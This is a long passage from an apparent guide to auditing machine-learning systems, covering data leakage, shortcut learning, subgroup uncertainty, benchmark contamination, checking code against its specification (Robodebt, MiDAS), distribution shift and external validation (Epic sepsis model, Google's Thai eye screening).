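| Choosing inputs with the test data included | They keep the 20 fields that best predict misses across all the records | Repeat the choice on training data only |
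| Duplicates | Two merged booking systems both contain the same appointment | Search for exact and near matches |
| Illegitimate inputs | Clerks fill in "reason for rebooking" after a miss | Ask when each field gets its value |
| Test data older than training data | Developers train on 2025 appointments and test on 2024 | Compare dates |
| Related records in both parts | One patient has appointments in training and test data | Search by patient, family and clinic |
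| Unrepresentative test data | Developers test only on patients with mobile phones | Compare the test data with everyone the model will score |

The right split between training and test data depends on the claim. The hospital will often score returning patients, so a test of that use can reasonably include patients who also appear in the training data, as long as the test appointments are later than the training ones. The same test would give little evidence about performance on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan count related records across the split as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same relationships.

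### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Together, the reviews had found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. The table lists some of the larger reviews.

| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Types of leakage found |
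|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | Illegitimate inputs; wrong time order; related records |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | No separate test set; preparing data together |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | Choosing inputs with the test data |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 | Related records |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | Wrong time order |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | Five types, including no separate test set |
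| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 | Choosing inputs with the test data |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | Several, including illegitimate inputs |
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 | Related records |
| Political science, 2023 | 12 | 4 | Preparing data together; illegitimate inputs; wrong time order |

These counts don't give the rate of leakage in each field, because the reviewers chose papers in different ways and some were looking for a particular error. The total is probably too low, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The list also covers only published science. Companies rarely let outsiders review their tests, so it's unclear whether commercial systems do better.

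Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 political science papers on predicting civil war whose code and data were available. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

To prevent such errors, Kapoor and Narayanan propose an information sheet with 21 questions, where developers must argue that their test is free of each type of leakage. The sheet would have revealed the errors in all four papers. An auditor can use the same questions, but needs the code and data to check the answers.

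### How much leakage changes a score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 test records also appear in the training data. If the model has memorised those 200 and gets 70% of the other 800 right, it scores 200 + 560 = 760 out of 1,000. The developer reports 76% accuracy, but the model is right only 70% of the time on records it has not seen.

Other kinds of leakage have very different effects. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran analyses of 2,047 tabular datasets, once correctly and once with a single deliberate error. *REFORMS*, Princeton University's recommendations for research with machine learning, gives scaling training and test data together as its example of leakage, but Roth found that this kind of error barely matters, typically changing the AUC by 0.005 or less. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the AUC by an average of 0.040 and inflated the result on 92% of datasets.

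That inflation is mostly luck. Suppose ten models are each right 70% of the time, and the developers test them on 200 records. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores will be about 1.5 standard errors above average, or around 75%, even though the models are equally good. Models tested on the same records tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice.

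An auditor with limited time should therefore ask first how many models the developers tried and whether they saw the test results while choosing. Roth's findings are less useful for images and text, which the experiments did not cover. Some preparation errors are also more serious than scaling. Developers often balance a dataset by creating artificial examples of the rare outcome, each similar to a real one. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites research on a dataset about births, where creating these examples before the split put near-copies of records in both the training and test data and inflated the accuracy.

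Vangala and colleagues show that a test shouldn't be accepted just because the score doesn't fall when the leaked records are deleted. In the most widely used collection of brain scans, 460 test images, or 28.8%, had a near-duplicate in the training data. The researchers trained nine types of network and tested them with and without those images. Removing the images lowered balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on each class, by only 0.009 on average.

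The remaining images still weren't independent of the training data. Each was a slice of a patient's scan, and the researchers could trace many back to an earlier release that included patient codes. Of the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also appeared in the training data. A search for duplicate images cannot find this overlap, because two slices of one tumour are different pictures.

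The duplicate search itself needs testing. A common method reduces each image to a short code and looks for similar codes. In a collection of chest X-rays with no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates, because chest X-rays all look rather alike. Vangala and colleagues switched to comparing the images' pixels and checked that the new method did not flag the chest X-rays.

Removing patients who appear in both the training and test data may not be enough to keep the two separate. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that test data for models that read tissue slides overlapped with training data by patient, and even more by hospital. *bioLeak* (2026) found near-identical biological samples in studies that were supposed to be separate. An auditor should search for overlap at each level where records could be related, such as patient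 or hospital, and report any levels they could not check with the available data.

### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its data but has no real connection to the task. Early research on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays made this almost inevitable, because researchers often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. Any difference between the collections, such as contrast or the style of lettering, therefore indicated whether an image was positive.

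Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of each image with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. In the first version of the test, the network separated each pair of collections with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.999. A network can therefore appear to diagnose COVID-19 by recognising an image's collection, even when most of the lungs are hidden.

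They also trained networks to recognise COVID-19 and tested them with negative images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The worst result was below chance and came when the left-out collection contained children's X-rays, which looked unlike the adult images in training.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, identified particular shortcuts. They trained networks in the same way as recently published models, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler models did no better, and the networks did no better in a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

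To find the cause, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and, often, the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers also used a network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and it often changed these letters too.

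Saliency maps only suggest an explanation, so the researchers tested that explanation by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps had much smaller effects. This is strong evidence that the network used the markers, although the published figures come from a single pair of images.

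A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, DeGrave and colleagues' networks could recognise a patient's sex in images from both sources, which would help them wherever men and women had different rates of COVID-19. The deployment check covers performance at new sites, but good performance there does not prove that a model uses medical evidence. According to the university's own account (Allen School, 2021), DeGrave thought hospitals were unlikely to have used these models widely, so the studies are better evidence of faulty testing than of harm to patients.

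The easiest way to check for shortcuts is to test how well a model does without the relevant information. Vangala and colleagues trained one on only the brain scans' file properties, such as image dimensions and file size. It distinguished tumour from no-tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some of the networks trained on the scans themselves. This shows that an image's label can nearly always be predicted from its source in this collection, so a high score is poor evidence that a network can recognise tumours. It doesn't prove that the networks trained on the scans used shortcuts, because they weren't given the file properties.

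Auditors can adapt this to other kinds of data. At the city hospital, they could train a model on only the clerk's ID number and the time of the clerk's last edit to the record. If the model predicts missed appointments well, the records probably contain traces of what clerks did after the appointment.

### Small subgroups

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) points out that an overall score can hide poor results for a particular group. Auditors therefore break results down by age, sex, ethnicity or disability, but the groups can quickly become too small to support a conclusion.

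If the hospital's model is right for 45 of 50 patients who need an interpreter, its accuracy for them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If it is right for 450 of 500 other patients, its accuracy is also 90%, but the interval is about 87% to 92%. The hospital can't conclude that the model works equally well for both groups, because its true accuracy could be ten points lower for patients who need an interpreter.

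Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends only on patients who missed their appointments. If five of the 50 missed theirs and the model flagged three of those five, its sensitivity is 60%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 88%.

Small groups can also produce gaps that aren't real. If an auditor compares 20 groups for which the model works equally well, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The auditor should name the most important groups before seeing the results, and treat any other gap as a reason to collect more data. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within five points, the auditor needs roughly 140 people in each group.

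The same uncertainty affects whole studies of rare events. One of the civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The reported AUC was 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

Published intervals can also be too narrow. Developers often use cross-validation, dividing the data into perhaps five parts and testing the model on each part after training it on the others. Roth found that the 95% interval usually calculated from those results contained the right value only 55% of the time. The five results aren't independent, because the training sets overlap. An auditor should prefer an interval from a separate test set.

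### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This problem, called contamination, is a form of duplicate leakage, but it is harder to check for because outsiders usually cannot search the training data.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of AI programming, shows how contamination and faulty tests can make a benchmark unreliable. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after human programmers screened out unsuitable problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some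 of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. In some of these, the tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed the tests on the faulty ones would score about 84%. A model that scored higher might have guessed the tests' unstated requirements or remembered the original solution.

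Contamination raises a model's score and faulty test items lower it, but an auditor cannot assume that the two effects cancel out. The auditor can check for contamination by comparing scores on problems published before and after the model's training data ends, or by giving the model the first half of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. Programmers can check for faulty items by reading a sample of failed answers and judging whether the test was wrong to reject them.

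A clean result from these checks is only weak evidence, since a model may have seen a translation or summary of the question. Private tasks are safer if at least two people have solved each one and confirmed that a correct answer passes. The doctors' letters in the earlier example are suitable because the vendor is unlikely to have them, but the hospital should not reuse them after sending them to the vendor.

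### Comparing the code with its specification

A good test score does not show that the live software calculates what its developers intended, because somebody may have copied a formula wrongly or installed an older version. To illustrate the checks with a simple rule, suppose a benefits agency pays a claimant 500 a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above 150.

**Known-answer tests.** The auditor works out some answers by hand and compares them with the software's. Somebody who earns 0 or 150 should receive 500. At 1,000 the payment should be 75, and at both 1,150 and 1,200 it should be zero, not −25 at the higher figure. Most of these cases are at or near a boundary, where programmers often make mistakes. A few such tests would also catch swapped formulas, a fault in the Dutch probation tool discussed later.

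In an **input sweep**, the auditor changes one input in small steps and keeps the others fixed. For example, the payment should never increase as earnings rise from 0 to 2,000. A machine-learning model's output may have no exact answer to compare it with, but a sudden jump still needs an explanation. If the hospital's scores change sharply between ages 99 and 100, the software may store ages in only two digits.

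In an **independent reimplementation**, a second programmer writes the calculation from the specification without looking at the original code. The auditor runs both programs on the same claims and investigates every difference. If 3,000 randomly chosen claims produce no differences, the true rate of differences is probably below 1 in 1,000, because the upper end of a 95% interval is then roughly 3 divided by the number of claims. A random sample may not include rare situations, so boundary tests are still needed.

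**Version history.** The auditor lists every change since the last full test and confirms that the tested version is the one now running. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. For a system built on a language model, the configuration includes the prompts, tools and workflow as well as the model. They recommend documenting every change and retesting whatever it affects.

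For the hospital's model, the auditor should also run stored appointments through the live system and compare the scores with those from the developers' test. For example, the developers may have measured a patient's notice in days, while the live system supplies it in hours. The scores would then be useless even though the model itself had not changed.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

All of these checks can miss an error in the specification. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not explain a difference, the system often divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights, but entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each one.

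Suppose somebody earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Under the simple payment rule above, they are entitled to 500 a fortnight while on benefits because they have no earnings. Averaging spreads the 26,000 of income over the whole year, at 1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce each payment to 75. The system would therefore calculate a debt of 425 × 13, or 5,525, even though the person owes nothing.

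In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on averaging.

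Reimplementing the averaging rule independently would have produced the same false debts. A known-answer test could have exposed them only if somebody had worked out the expected answer from the law rather than the specification. The auditor therefore has to check the specification against the law as well as the code against the specification.

Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, which its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. According to the claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system spread wages evenly over a three-month period, so it could treat people as having hidden income in weeks when they had earned nothing. They said it also sent claimants a questionnaire and found them guilty of fraud by default if they did not answer within ten days.

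The agency later reviewed its fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong. That makes about 44,000 false findings in total, more than twice the 20,000 that Raji and colleagues give.

The lower error rate among cases with staff involvement doesn't prove that staff corrected the system, because the two groups of cases may have differed. But a 44% error rate is a poor result for any safeguard. An auditor could have found the wage fault with an input sweep, by keeping total earnings the same and moving them between weeks. If the system's verdict stayed the same when all the wages fell outside the weeks on benefits, the rule was wrong.

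### How often audits reach beyond the model

Both scandals involved simple calculations, and the harm depended on how data, rules, letters and official decisions interacted. Aviation engineers have audited such interactions since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as an example of what can happen when such audits fail. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in responding to its errors.

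Davis and colleagues searched for AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together, or how the system works with its surroundings. Their search, from November 2024, returned 4,259 documents. Removing 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted documents left 2,791 to screen, of which they kept 58, or about 2%. This figure can't be read as the share of AI audits that look beyond the model, because many of the excluded documents weren't AI audits and the search covered mainly academic databases.

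Of those 58 documents, 65.5% only proposed or described a method and did not apply an existing one. Technical performance was the most common thing to assess, at 69%. Only 10.3% considered whether connected parts were compatible, and 6.9% considered whether anyone had clear authority over the system's decisions. Some claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the model's accuracy. Davis and colleagues also cite research by Rismani and others, who found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

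This is partly a problem of access. Different companies may own the data, the model and the software around it, yet only about a quarter of the 58 documents discussed a role for outside vendors. The city hospital has an easier task because it built its own model. An auditor there could follow 20 appointments from the original booking through the data extract, the score and the clerk's screen to the phone call, checking at each step that the right information had arrived.

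## Checking whether the system fits the place where it is used

A model can pass every check of its data, tests and code at a city hospital and still be unsuitable for a rural clinic, because those checks rely on the hospital's records. To check the deployment context, the auditor lists the conditions the developers assumed, records the actual conditions at the new site and tests any differences that could change the model's results. The deployer can then accept the model, recalibrate or retrain it, restrict its use, or reject it.

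| Condition | City hospital, where the developers built the model | Country clinic | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults, who miss 10% of appointments | Children brought by parents, who miss 2% | Measure errors on the clinic's own records |
| Definitions of inputs | "Notice" means days since the booking | "Notice" means days since the doctor's referral | Calculate 50 patients' inputs both ways |
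| Equipment | Online system records changes at once | Receptionist types up a paper diary each evening | Check how old the data is when the model runs |
| Workflow | Clerks phone flagged patients two days ahead | Clinic books many patients on the day | Count the appointments that the model scores in time |
| Resources | Three clerks make calls | One receptionist also runs the front desk | Compare flags per day with possible calls |
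| Period | 2023 and 2024 | 2026, after a bus route closed | Compare results before and after the closure |

The auditor should fill in the first column of conditions from the developer's documentation. Filling in the second usually requires a visit to the place where the system is used, because a manager may not know, for example, that the receptionist still keeps a paper diary.

A difference between where a system was built and where it is used is worth testing if the model uses the factor that differs, if the outcome depends on it, or if it could stop staff from acting on a score. Definitions are a good place to start, because a single mismatch can make every score unreliable and an auditor can find it in an afternoon. Differences in population usually take longer to assess, as with a formula built on Swedish data that the Dutch probation service used on Dutch offenders.

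### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Let X stand for the inputs, such as age and distance from the clinic, and Y for the outcome, here a missed appointment. P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y given X) is the risk of a missed appointment for patients with particular inputs.

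| Shift | What changes | Example | Can the auditor detect it without outcome data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs ("covariate shift") | P(X) changes, but P(Y given X) does not | More patients are over 65, but they miss appointments as often as city patients of that age | Yes |
| In how common the outcome is ("label shift") | P(Y) changes, but P(X given Y) does not | Misses fall from 10% to 2%, but the patients who miss appointments have the same characteristics as before | Only by making an assumption |
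| In the relation between them ("concept shift") | P(Y given X) changes | A free minibus starts running, so patients who live far away no longer miss more appointments | No |

For label shift, the assumption is that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both sites. The auditor can then work backwards from the share of appointments that the model flags. If *p* is the unknown share of missed appointments:

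share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

At the country clinic the model flags 110 of 1,000 appointments. If *p* is the share of appointments that patients miss, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% give 0.11 = 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* is 2%. But when the outcome is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the true specificity were 91%, the same 110 flags would give a *p* of 3.9%, nearly twice as high.

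No such calculation exists for concept shift. When the minibus starts running, patients still live in the same places, so the model gives them the same scores as before. An auditor can discover that the scores are now wrong only from a record of who turned up. Real sites also tend to have all three shifts at once. The country clinic has younger patients, fewer missed appointments and parents who decide whether to come, so an auditor who finds one kind of shift there shouldn't assume it is the only one.

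### The population stability index

Banks often measure shifts in their inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). The auditor divides people into groups and compares each group's share in the design data, *e* (for "expected"), with its share at the site, *a* (for "actual"):

PSI = sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose a hospital in a seaside town popular with retired people also wants the model. In the city data, 50% of patients were under 40, 30% were aged 40 to 64 and 20% were 65 or over. In the seaside town, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

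| Age group | Design share, *e* | Site share, *a* | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 65 or over | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.241 |

By custom, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as a small shift, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. Some put the upper cut-off at 0.2, which would make the seaside town's 0.24 a large shift instead of a moderate one. The index also depends on how the auditor groups the patients. Merging the two older groups would lower it to 0.17.

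Small samples also inflate the index. With ten groups, a large design dataset and only 50 patients from the site, the PSI would average about 0.18 even if the two populations were identical.

The PSI can't show whether accuracy has fallen, because its formula doesn't include outcomes. Suppose the model is right for 90% of patients under 40, 85% of the middle age group and 70% of the oldest. Its overall accuracy would be 84.5% in the city and 80.5% in the seaside town. If it were right for 85% of patients in every age group, its accuracy would be 85% in both places. The PSI is 0.24 in either case, and the minibus would leave it at zero.

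The index is still useful for deciding where to look first. An auditor can calculate it for 40 inputs in a few minutes, before the site has collected any outcomes, and a very high value is often caused by a change of units or a field the site leaves blank.

### External validation, recalibration and retraining

An auditor needs an external validation to find out whether a model works at a new site. This is a test of the finished model on people or data from outside the setting where it was developed. Coston and colleagues relate it to external validity, the degree to which a study's claims hold in the real world. They list three ways to strengthen external validity, taken from experimental research: choosing a task like the one in the field, choosing participants similar to those in the field, and comparing how people behave in the study and in the field.

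The auditor keeps the model fixed, runs it on the site's past records using only the information available at the time, and compares its scores with what happened. The auditor can also run a silent trial, in which the model scores live cases but nobody sees the scores. A silent trial takes longer, but it also tests the site's data feed, and staff can't change the outcomes by acting on the scores.

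If the test goes badly, the remedy depends on which result is poor. Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score without changing the ranking. In the city, 10% of appointments are missed, so the odds of a miss are 1 to 9. At the country clinic, they are 1 to 49. If the only change is label shift, the auditor can correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by (1/49) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.18. A patient with a 20% risk in the city has odds of 0.25, which become 0.046 after correction, a risk of about 4.4%.

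When other things have changed as well, the developer can fit a correction to outcomes from the site:

log-odds of new prediction = *a* + *b* × log-odds of old prediction

Here *a* raises or lowers all the predictions, and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. Because only two numbers need estimating, a few hundred outcomes may be enough if they include plenty of missed appointments. But if *b* is positive, recalibration leaves the order of the patients and the AUC unchanged, so it can't fix a model that ranks patients badly.

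Retraining can improve the ranking because it refits the model's internal parameters to local data. This takes far more outcomes. At a clinic where patients miss 2% of appointments, the developer would need records of 50,000 appointments to collect 1,000 missed ones, which could take a small clinic decades. Retraining also produces a new model, which needs its own test on cases kept out of training.

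*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them (72%), there was no publicly reported test at more than one site. Manufacturers may have held unpublished results, and the figure is a poor guide to today's rate because the regulator has authorised many more devices since then. A buyer should still ask how many sites a developer tested at and how much the results varied between them.

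*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of predictive models built into hospital record software by Epic, the company behind the sepsis model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.77 for its model that predicts missed appointments, but one outside study found 0.58 among about 92,000 outpatients and another found 0.65 among 1,406 people with HIV. Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions also did worse than the company's figure, which came from a single site. But its model for spotting patients who are getting worse performed almost as well as the company reported, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 compared with Epic's 0.80.

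### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known of these external validations covers the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, the hospital's threshold. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%).

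The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was only 33%. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them, 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in good time.

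Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning that should come before real use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company described the threshold as fairly low, suited to a rapid response team that wants alerts on more patients. Epic is right that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold would not change the AUC.

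The gap is better explained by a difference in what Epic and the Michigan researchers measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition that matters less to patients. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 is therefore partly a problem with the target variable and can't be attributed to the move to a new hospital alone.

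Cleaner evidence about place comes from a study of the same model at nine hospitals in one network, by researchers from the University of Michigan and two other universities. Patel and colleagues list AUCs for the hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis and best at two where fewer than 5% did. It also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could have learned little from the network's average about how well the model worked for its own patients.

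Epic released a second version in 2022, a different type of model that hospitals can fit to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had fitted the model locally. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

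| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

One hospital can't just copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of the cases in the test. If Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more alerts. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which is more common at Emory and MetroHealth than at the two specialist centres.

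Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model had a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 69.9%, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases. Whether the model suits a hospital therefore depends partly on how quickly its laboratory works.

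False alarms remain a problem, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The study also can't show how the model performs without local fitting, or whether it saves lives. Because clinicians could see the alerts, they may have ordered more of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded sepsis rate, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

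Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided that problem with a silent trial. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits, then ran it on 198,494 later ones without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions the researchers used.

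Even the middle figure, 0.89, is partly due to easy cases. About two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. An auditor should ask for results on the patients staff would have to make a decision about. Local testing also has to cover the version in use, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the old model.

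### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also rank and classify cases well but fail because a site can't supply the inputs it needs. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, whose results could take ten weeks. Google's system was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

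*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) reports on a system used at 11 Thai clinics, where the researchers watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease.

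The clinics also lacked the internet connection the system needed. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The system can't be blamed for every rejection, because human specialists also found many Thai photographs ungradable. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* examined 19,408 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, taken in 2015 and 2017 with cameras of between 2 and 18 megapixels. Specialists judged 20.9% of them ungradable. In an earlier test of Google's model by Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 4,595 of 29,943 Thai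 images (15%) were not gradable. Anyone planning the launch could have learned from the programme's archive that hundreds of patients in every few thousand would need another route to a diagnosis.

The system did well on accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4%. Specialists who checked the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have passed the system and missed most of the nurses' complaints.

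The auditor should therefore report how many people get a result as well as how accurate the results are. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 80 of whom have serious eye disease. The system rejects the images of 200 people, including 16 of the 80, and detects 90% of the cases among the rest. It identifies about 58 of the 80 on the day, or 72%. The 16 whose images it rejected depend on a second appointment, which some will be unable to attend.

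Google responded by changing the procedure. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began reviewing the ungradable images alongside patients' medical records, so the clinic no longer referred all of these patients automatically. This repaired much of the harm to patients without changing the model.

Two studies from India show why an auditor should check whether a system was tested with similar equipment and operators, not just in the same country. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial product developed with hospital photographs of patients with dilated pupils. Field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and did not dilate anyone's pupils. Among 11,199 people, the product found 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of its referrals were correct. *Performance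 of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease in a clinical setting. The products and the grades of disease differed, so comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of the camera.

### Writing down the permitted conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles specify more exactly where a system may run. They define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work, including the weather, time of day, area and type of road. The idea comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation.

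UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in lane, shows how specific such limits can be. Its first version allowed the system to drive only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical separation between opposing traffic, and at no more than 60 km/h. The car must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down and stop safely. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added technical requirements.

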